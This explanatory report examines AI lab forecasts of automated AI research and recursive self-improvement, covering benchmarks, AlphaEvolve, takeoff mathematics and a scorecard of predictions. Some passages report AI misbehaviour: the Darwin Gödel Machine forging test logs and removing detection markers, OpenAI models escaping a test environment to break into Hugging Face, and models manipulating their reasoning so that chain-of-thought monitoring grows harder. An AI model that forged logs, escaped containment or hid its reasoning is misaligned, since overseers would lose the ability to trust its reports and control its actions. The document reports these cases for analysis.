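In *Automating AI Research*, the 4 May issue of his newsletter Import AI, Clark (2026) gave a probability of "60%+" that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He didn't expect it in 2026. He put the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

If that 30% covers the whole period to the end of 2027, Clark gives about another 30% to 2028 alone. If there has been no success by the start of 2028, the chance of one that year would be 30 out of the remaining 70, or 43%. The other 40% is the chance that it hasn't happened by the end of 2028. In that case, he said in remarks quoted by ForkLog, the current approach probably has some deficiency and people will have to invent a way past it.

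Clark argues that AI research is mostly hard work rather than inspiration. Researchers take a system that works, give it more data and computing power, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), are rare. He thinks AI can't yet produce radical new ideas but could still improve itself without them, though more slowly. So his forecast could come true without a large speed-up.

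His evidence is a collection of benchmarks, and he says openly that each has flaws:

- On CORE-Bench, where AI has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
- On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.
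- In a test at Anthropic, models try to make the training of a small language model run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- On PostTrainBench, AI agents take small models and train them to do better on various tests. The best agents score 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions of the same models that human experts trained.

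PostTrainBench is the most relevant of these because AI would have to train a better model to build its successor. AI is still well behind people on this test, and the models it has to train there are tiny. Clark expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but thinks this may happen first with small models, since the best ones cost far more and take many people to build.

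He also acknowledges doubts about AI's creativity. A team of mathematicians tried a Google model on around 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and found one of them interesting. OpenAI has since answered a series of long-standing questions, so that result seems dated for mathematics, though not necessarily for AI research.

Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it's unclear how much of AI research it can automate. If he is right that research is nearly all hard work, a company could automate 99% of it, which would be an enormous change, and his forecast would still be false because the company would need people for the rest.

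His wording also leaves some room for dispute. In the newsletter, the milestone is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", but Axios reported it as a model fully training its successor. A company might have a system capable of this and still choose to keep people involved, as OpenAI says it wants to.

Clark says he relied mainly on public information, so outsiders can examine his forecast, which is personal and not Anthropic's official view. It is a little more cautious than Amodei's if Amodei's hunch means even odds of the country of geniuses within two years, by February 2028. Clark's odds of reaching the easier milestone by that date would be only slightly above 30%.

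### Tasks that take weeks, in 2027

*When AI builds itself* starts its extrapolation from Opus 3, which in March 2024 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half. Anthropic wrote that if task length keeps doubling every four months, AI could do tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027.

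The forecast depends on that condition, but it could still hold if progress slowed somewhat. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 2.7 doublings from the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached in early 2026. Those doublings would take eleven months at the recent pace, or nineteen at the older pace of one every seven months, which is still within 2027. The pace matters more for four-week tasks, which models would reach in spring 2027 at the recent pace but only in spring 2028 at the older one.

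Some people expect the trend to speed up. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra thought it not unreasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. That would require task length to double about every three months.

The forecast could come true without AI research being automated. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks and identify the failures, since METR's measure requires success only half the time. Anthropic gave no year for AI that builds and trains models by itself, and the essay's timeline marks that stage "20XX?". Nolan (2026) covered the essay for Fortune under the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, which is more definite than the timeline.

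### Has the date moved?

| Statement | Milestone | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "Could"; may take "much longer" |
| Amodei, after the Paris summit, February 2025 | Country of geniuses | 2026 or 2027; 2030 at the latest | "Possibly"; "almost certainly" |
| Anthropic, White House submission, March 2025 | Powerful AI, easier definition | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest; January 2029 at the latest | "Could"; "will" |
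| Anthropic, web summary of the submission | Powerful AI, easier definition | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years; the next few years | "Decent chance"; "very strong chance" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI autonomously builds the next generation | One to two years | "May" |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Country of geniuses | One to three years; ten years | About 50%; at least 90% |
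| Clark, May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; at least 60% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | "Could", if the trend holds |

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI is now about a year later than it was. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and presented this as what he had said in *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay was fifteen months old, so one to two years now meant 2027 or the start of 2028. He had nonetheless become more confident that AI would surpass people in all areas.

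The web summary's date of late 2026 or early 2027 no longer holds as the expected date. Amodei's February 2026 forecast gave even odds by 2028 or 2029, one to two years later. He thought early 2027 was about the earliest possible date.

The late-2026 half of the forecast period is almost over, and AI is still well short of Amodei's definition of a "country of geniuses". He told Patel that if one existed, everyone in Washington would know it. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, while a country of geniuses could presumably lead nearly all of it. If AI still falls short by spring, the forecast in the web summary will have failed, but Amodei's hunch won't have, because he allowed for an error of a year or two. In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down. If they do, a late arrival will be weaker evidence that he misjudged the technology.

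## What has Google DeepMind predicted?

Google DeepMind appears never to have named a date for an automated AI researcher. Its leaders have given dates for AGI instead. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, gives even odds of a basic form of AGI by 2028. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, who ran the company until August 2026, has given even odds of a more demanding form by 2030. In autumn 2026 Google's leaders began to say that recursive self-improvement was under way, but didn't say when it would be complete.

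### Legg's and Hassabis's dates for AGI

In a blog post of December 2009, before the company existed, Legg wrote that AI of roughly human level was most likely to arrive in about 2025. His average estimate was later, 2028, because he thought the date could easily slip into the 2030s, and his 90% range was 2018 to 2036. He expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially for decades, which would make it very valuable to find learning methods that improve with more of both. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he repeated that figure on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025.

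On the podcast he gave the date for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the mental tasks people can typically do. To test for it, he would first give the system a broad set of tasks on which human performance is known. A team would then spend months looking for anything a typical person can do that the system can't. If they found nothing, he would call it AGI. He expects "full AGI" perhaps three to six years later. That system could match the greatest human achievements, such as new theories in physics.

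Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including those of the best scientists. He has suggested that one way to test for it is to see whether an AI that knew only what Einstein knew could come up with general relativity. In April 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. A month later he said it would come just after 2030, while Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said it would come just before 2030. In January 2026 Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%.

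Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are closer than they look. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg would expect full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis gives even odds of something similar by a slightly earlier date.

Neither is a forecast of automated AI research. A typical person can't design a training experiment, so minimal AGI might not be able to either. AGI as Hassabis defines it could certainly do AI research, so automated AI research should be at least as likely as his version of AGI by the same date, as with Amodei's country of geniuses. His forecast is therefore compatible with OpenAI's goal of March 2028 but doesn't support that date.

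Hassabis's date is harder to calculate than Amodei's, which rests largely on a trend, because it may depend on breakthroughs whose timing can't be predicted from past scores. In *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an on-stage interview at Google's developer conference, Hassabis said that AGI "may require one or two more new breakthroughs" as well as taking existing methods as far as they will go.

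Brin guessed that better algorithms would matter even more than more and better chips. He gave the example of simulating how stars and planets pull on one another, where algorithms have improved faster than hardware. If AI progress works the same way, an AI that could find better algorithms would be very valuable, so it matters whether AI can do that without people.

### The exchange at Davos

Hassabis and Amodei discussed the automation of AI research at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research build the next generation of models. He thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do. He acknowledged that AI couldn't speed up every part of the loop, because making chips and training models take time. But he found it hard to see how closing the loop could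 take more than a few years, and guessed it would happen faster than people imagine.

Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a person in it. He could see it working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. He was more doubtful about the natural sciences. An AI can propose a chemical compound or make a prediction about physics, but somebody may have to run an experiment to test it, which is slow. Robots and other hardware would slow the loop further. He thought closing the loop in messy fields like these might require AGI.

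He also thought that AI could solve problems people had already stated but couldn't yet come up with a good question or a new theory. He considered that much harder, and the highest form of scientific creativity.

The argument about physical experiments is weaker for AI research than for chemistry, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. It still applies in part, because AI researchers have to wait for large training runs, which can take months and are so expensive that a company can afford only a few. Amodei had conceded this when he mentioned training time. The two men disagree mainly about how long the delays will be.

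The argument about questions applies fully to AI research. OpenAI's models have since solved long-standing problems in mathematics, but mathematicians had posed them. Anthropic's test is more relevant because it measured research judgement, and the models rarely beat a researcher's choice that was already good. That result supports Hassabis's view as of early 2026, although the models were improving quickly.

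If Hassabis is right, AI could greatly speed up the engineering while people still set the direction. Progress would then be more likely to stay gradual, as Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes.

### AlphaEvolve, an early working example

By the time of the Davos panel, Google DeepMind already had a system that had improved the training of its own models. It announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write programs and keeps the ones that work best, in a process modelled on evolution:

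1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other versions that did well and their scores.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code. A small, fast model produces many ideas, and a larger one produces fewer but better ideas.
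4. The evaluator runs the new versions. Cheap tests can come first, so that bad versions don't use up much computing.
5. The best versions go into the database, which also keeps a variety of approaches so that the search doesn't get stuck on one. The cycle then starts again from step 2.

A language model can make many bad suggestions in step 3 without doing harm, because the evaluator rejects them. In mathematics, the process produced a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which came from a method published in 1969.

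Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres, where each machine runs several jobs at once. When a machine runs out of memory, any processors still idle can't be used. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines that reduces this waste, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google announced it.

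AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The difference between those numbers is another example of Amdahl's law. Running 23% faster cuts the operation's time by about 19%, so a 1% overall saving implies that the operation took up only about 5% of training time. Even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%.

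Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise such code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But AlphaEvolve barely changed how long the next model took to train. Its developers called the gains moderate and wrote that each cycle of using AlphaEvolve to improve its own successor takes months.

AlphaEvolve was a case of AI improving the process that makes AI, but it fits Hassabis's doubts, because people chose the problem and decided what counted as better. The method also needs an automatic evaluator, ideally a fast one. A machine can run a thousand one-minute tests in less than 17 hours, but a thousand week-long training runs, one after another, would take about 19 years. Companies can run tests in parallel or on small models, but parallel tests need more chips, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

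### From larger models to the "RSI treadmill"

In July 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that the next generation needed "much larger base models", according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026). Google had started its most ambitious pretraining run so far, for Gemini 4. Pichai also said that Google's models had to improve at coding.

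Google reorganised the laboratory on 5 August. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reported that Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day management. Jeff Dean, the previous chief scientist, left to start Discovery Loop, a company in which Google is investing. It aims to build models that improve themselves with little or no human help.

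Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing Gemini for more than a year. The next day, Hassabis told staff how AI could advance science and change society, the long-term questions he would now focus on, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. Brin had been urging staff since the spring to commit fully to Gemini and move faster. Brin and Pichai, not Hassabis, announced the change of outlook in October.

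In a video Google published on 14 October about its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. He said researchers and the model now "work hand in hand to make the next version", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. This is a fairly modest claim about the present. Any company whose researchers rely on AI could make it, because it doesn't include an estimate of how much faster the next version arrives.

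Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon, published at about the same time, was much more cautious. The company had found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. It based this mainly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, a small group that could have overestimated or underestimated the speed-up. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. People also remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. Argon scored unusually well for its date, which the company attributed to investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

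Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science, took a view closer to Brin's. He wrote on X that the process speeds up when the team refining a model asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips. If such requests became common, it would mean that researchers with limited resources valued the model's work more than extra experiments of their own.

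### Pichai's twelve months

Pichai described full automation as further away. In *Sundar Pichai*, Kantrowitz asked him in October whether accelerating toward recursive self-improvement (RSI) was concerning, given that AI systems had recently escaped their controls. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," Pichai answered. He described progress toward RSI as a continuum, said agents currently help researchers with various parts of building a model, and expected further progress in 2027.

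He also said that the whole industry was short of computing power because its current supply depends on decisions made two years ago. In remarks collected in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he added that everyone wished they had twice what they had planned for. That shortage would limit the loop even if the models were good enough.

Some people inside the companies expect the end of that continuum much sooner. Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies the risks of AI, interviewed researchers for a report published the same month. Most of them, including some from Google DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months, or between January and October 2027. This is the closest thing to a date from inside Google DeepMind, but it comes from individuals, not the company. It also depends heavily on what they meant by recursive self-improvement, which by Brin's standard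 had already begun.

In a call with investors on 28 October, Pichai said he expected the next twelve months to bring "continued acceleration because of RSI", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). This forecast is compatible with being far from the end state, because AI can speed up research long before it replaces the researchers. The tone may also differ partly because he was answering a question about danger in the interview, while on the call he was explaining to investors what they would get for their money.

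The word "continued" is harder to reconcile with the safety report, because it implies that recursive self-improvement was already accelerating progress, only weeks after Google DeepMind had reported no significant effect. Pichai did have some evidence that Argon made programmers more productive. Teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used it to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. But those teams build products, so their gains don't show that AI research is faster.

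Pichai didn't say how to judge his forecast. The obvious measure is Google DeepMind's own assessment. If the laboratory repeats it in autumn 2027 and finds a significant end-to-end speed-up that it attributes to AI, he will have been right. More code or a stronger Gemini wouldn't be enough to show this, because Google is also spending far more on computing.

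## What is meant by saying that takeoff has begun and will be gentle?

On 10 June 2025 Sam Altman published a short essay that begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Altman thought the singularity had begun and that living through it would be "impressive but manageable". The singularity is an old name for the time when AI overtakes people and technology starts to change at a pace nobody can predict. Leaders of all three companies have since made similar claims, but they don't all mean the same thing. By autumn 2026 Altman agreed that the companies needed to control the pace.

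### Altman's argument

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* starts from the idea that the "least-likely part of the work is behind us". The insights behind GPT-4 and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had been hard to find, but he expected them to take AI much further.

He thought that perhaps the most significant use of AI was to speed up AI research. Scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he expected existing tools to help them find ideas for better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

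Two other feedback loops would add to it. The money AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Also, if people made the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

Altman expected takeoff to feel gentle because people adapt. They soon go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". As an example, he said that in 2020, a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded much stranger than the next five years turned out to be.

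He did not claim that AI was "completely autonomously updating its own code", and gave no date for that. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took him to mean that researchers were using AI to help them build better AI, and placed him in the slow or "slowish" takeoff camp. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* explains that the opposite camp expects a fast takeoff, in which a tireless self-improving AI quickly becomes superintelligent.

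A system that rewrote some of its own code already existed. Kahn describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the researcher Jeff Clune and the Japanese company Sakana AI had presented a few weeks before the essay. It is a coding agent, made of a language model and the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at a programming test, proposes one change to that software, makes it and retakes the test. Working versions go into an archive, even if they score worse, and the agent can start its next change from any of them. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, rose from 20% to 50%. But the language model inside it stayed the same, so this was a long way from an AI that builds its successor.

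### Why smooth growth can still be fast

An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every equal period. If an ability doubles every four months, on any date it is twice what it was four months earlier and half what it will be four months later. The curve therefore looks the same from every point, much as Altman described.

Altman says that takeoff has started and that progress looks the same from every point on the curve. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if every point looks the same, nothing on the curve marks the start of a takeoff, during which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

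Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The first *n* doublings together take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches 40 months but never reaches it. Any number of doublings would fit into less than three and a half years.

| Total growth | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4 months | Each doubling 10% longer |
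|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (3 doublings) | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |

If doubling times shrink, AI would become a million times as capable, on whatever scale is in use, five months before steady doubling would make it a thousand times as capable. Nobody would see a sudden jump, because each doubling is only slightly quicker than the last. It is also hard to tell early on which path AI is following, because after about a year the three paths are only a month or so apart (first row), and tests of AI aren't precise enough to detect that difference.

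In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The path with shrinking doubling times reaches one at month 40, but a steady exponential never does. Taken literally, Altman's title and his smooth exponential describe different kinds of growth.

Real growth can't become infinite, because chips or electricity run short and training a model takes time. If such limits meant that no doubling could take less than a month, the shrinking doubling times would reach that minimum around month 31, after about 14 doublings. AI would then be roughly 16,000 times as capable as at the start, compared with about 200 times under steady doubling. The limit would prevent infinite growth, but it would take effect too late to make the growth gentle.

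Real limits could come sooner. Mint expects limits on how fast an AI can improve itself, at least at first, because building a model takes many specialists, from the people who find training data to the teams that check for harm, and some of their work is harder to automate. The speaker in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considered several possible bottlenecks, including diminishing returns, having to retrain each model from scratch, and expensive experiments, but judged none of them decisive. The speaker guessed that software progress (all AI progress that doesn't come from more computing power) might become ten times faster once AI could do all AI research.

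The 10% in the example is an illustration. Using the average of the estimates Chan and colleagues discuss, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last, which would lower the limit from 40 months to under 17. That holds only for full automation with ample computing power, and the estimates are uncertain.

METR's measurements suggest that progress has sped up, since the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from about seven. This is evidence against exponential growth at a fixed rate. But one fall in the doubling time doesn't show that it will keep falling, because a single improvement in training methods could speed up progress once and leave it at the new rate.

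### A decade of research in a month

Altman's essay also describes a much less gentle possibility. If AI makes it possible to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", he wrote, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". Those would be speed-ups of 10x and 120x, and he didn't say how likely either was.

Doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month, is far beyond a larval version of self-improvement. By Amdahl's law, research can't become ten times faster unless AI takes over at least 90% of the work, and 120 times faster requires more than 99%. Amodei estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by about 5% in the summer of 2025, when the essay was new. At that rate, a decade of research would take about nine and a half years.

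Scientists told Altman they were two or three times as productive as before, but even if they were, their field wasn't necessarily moving that much faster. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the figure itself, asking why their wages hadn't risen as much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that wages respond slowly to such changes and don't simply follow output.

Speed-ups of 10x or 120x would leave very little time for safety work. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to learn how to align superintelligence. Four years of AI progress would take about five months at 10x and 12 days at 120x. AI could speed up safety research too, but some safety work, such as observing how a model behaves over months of use or passing a law, can't go much faster.

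### Three meanings of "gentle"

"Gentle" could mean that AI's capabilities grow without sudden jumps, that society changes slowly, or that there is enough time for safety work. Any one of these could be true without the others. Altman makes a reasonable case that there will be no sudden jumps and a weaker case that society will change slowly, but he gives almost no reason to expect enough time for safety work.

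Altman bases his expectation of no sudden jumps on the previous five years. Amodei agrees with him about the past. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities behind the public's swings between excitement and disappointment. He also wrote there that the loop in which AI helps to build AI was "gathering steam month by month". The two statements are compatible, since growth can be smooth while it speeds up.

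Lockwood comments that AI's progress is jagged up close and smooth from a distance. The close view matters more for safety, because a company has to test and release a particular model, which may be much better than the last at something dangerous even if average progress over several years is smooth. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones.

**Slow effects on society.** Altman wrote that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that a new social contract probably won't come all at once. But he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, and imagined the world solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next.

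Mowshowitz replied that people probably loved their families and swam in lakes in 10,000 BCE too, so this is a very low bar. He also argued that the world would become strange when superintelligence was built, not when it was merely close, and he called the present "calm before the storm". His most important objection is that people can't adapt to something that kills them or is too capable for them to compete with. Altman's examples of adaptation, such as the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution, all come from a world in which people were the most capable agents.

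Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* gives a better argument for slow effects than people's ability to adapt to anything. Businesses have to reorganise their work before they can make full use of AI, and workers have to learn when to trust it, so even a very fast takeoff inside the AI companies could take much longer to change daily life. But the same delays would make society slow to protect itself. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a chief technology officer at Google, wrote that democracies, economies and legal systems weren't built to absorb AI at its present rate of advance.

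**Enough time for safety work.** Altman's plan is first to solve alignment, which he defines as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He didn't estimate how long solving alignment would take, or suggest what to do if AI improved faster than alignment research. Mowshowitz complained that a plan to "solve alignment" leaves out how to do it.

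The Darwin Gödel Machine shows on a small scale why people need time to check an AI's work. Its developers found that it sometimes claimed to have run tests on its code when it hadn't, and even forged the logs. When they rewarded it for doing this less, it often improved, but in some cases it removed the markers they were using to detect the false claims, although they had told it not to. They caught this easily because they had a record of every change to the code. The same check would be much harder for a company whose AI did a decade of research in a month, because its staff wouldn't have time to read the record, even if it was complete.

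### Later claims that it has begun

Altman went further on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). Elon Musk wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the break-in.

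Whether they were right depends on how "singularity" is defined. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's gradual change, in which people could treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has come. This makes Altman's claim hard to test, because he hasn't said what would count against it.

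Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in wasn't proof of a singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Riemer and Peter, who teach at the University of Sydney, reject the comparison between AI and people that the term "singularity" relies on. In a passage quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they argue that there is "no single ladder" on which AI could overtake people, because it far exceeds them at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

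Hassabis has been more cautious, saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios, which collected his remark and Altman's in August, defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. AI that gives researchers modest help could fit that definition, and could also fit Brin's later remark about a "treadmill". Axios also noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. Anthropic had written "We are not there yet" in June about full recursive self-improvement.

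In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was more definite, writing in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. If he is right, takeoff has begun in the sense that progress is accelerating, not only in the sense that AI helps researchers. Others can test this claim because he gave a cause and an approximate starting date. METR has since found some support for it, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

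Amodei didn't think the process would be gentle if companies left it alone. He warned that it could outrun their ability to understand and control AI, and that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

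The same month, OpenAI admitted it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned AI. It wrote that it couldn't assume safety work would keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Pachocki explained why monitoring was already getting harder. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. It avoids training the model on how these steps look, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in them. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's tests indicate that it can rely on this method less and less. Monitoring can therefore get harder even if models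 improve gradually.

The warnings became stronger in the following months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Three days later Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said that models might be able to train the next generation without human oversight "as early as next year" if nobody intervened. He called that prospect "extremely dangerous" (Rediff, *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement*, 2026).

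### Has "gentle" survived?

Altman's description of the curve has held up fairly well so far. AI has improved faster in 2026, but without an obvious break, and ordinary life has changed much less than the models have. One commentator quoted in The Week accepts that a "gentler singularity" may be under way and sees no evidence of "a runaway cycle beyond human control".

The hope that there would be enough time for safety work has fared much worse. Altman ended his essay by wishing for AI to scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Thirteen months later his company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI now says that safety may not keep up. The transition could still be gentle if the companies choose to slow down enough, but in 2025 Altman presented gentleness mainly as a result of steady progress and people's ability to adapt.

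His image of the event horizon also looks doubtful. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack, which would make little sense if events were already beyond anyone's control. It is less clear that the whole industry could slow down for a year or two, as Amodei wants. When OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week.

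## Which predictions have come due, and how did they turn out?

The companies' record so far is mixed. OpenAI plausibly has the AI research intern it promised, but only OpenAI has assessed this. Sam Altman was right that AI would produce new insights in 2026. Dario Amodei expected AI to take over coding sooner than it did. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will probably turn out to be wrong.

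| Claim | Test | Main evidence | Who judged | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated research intern by September 2026 | Does well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that take people days | Heavy use by researchers; rising success rates | OpenAI | Plausibly met, but not independently tested |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Share of code AI writes | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Amodei, for Anthropic | Wrong for the industry; arguable for Anthropic |
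| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code by March 2026 | Share of code AI writes | The same, and over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026 | Nobody | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI might do most or all of software engineers' work by January 2027 at the latest | Share of whole assignments AI finishes alone | OpenAI's agents finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone | Nobody | Not met; seven weeks left |
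| Altman: AI that finds novel insights in 2026 | At least one confirmed case | New mathematical proofs | Mathematicians and proof-checking software | Met |
| Anthropic's web summary: powerful AI by early 2027 | Anthropic's four-part definition | Agents still fail at long, open-ended work | Nobody | Very likely to fail by the end of March |

### OpenAI's automated research intern

When OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal, most of its evidence was about how much its researchers used AI. OpenAI wrote that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the researchers worked.

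The figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, although *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that it may sound like three additional researchers for each human one. A researcher who leaves three agents running all day adds three agent-workdays even if they produce nothing useful.

The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By October these figures had risen to about $2,400 and $23,000. More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT. This shows that researchers find agents worth trying on a lot of work, but not that the work is worth what it costs,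 because the researchers don't pay for it themselves.

Success rates are better evidence. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. In the September announcement, which covered the months up to July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene at least once.

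OpenAI got its September success rates by having an AI agent classify researchers' sessions with coding agents. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Those sessions may have succeeded more or less often than the rest. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that part of the later improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learn what agents are good at and assign them more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same.

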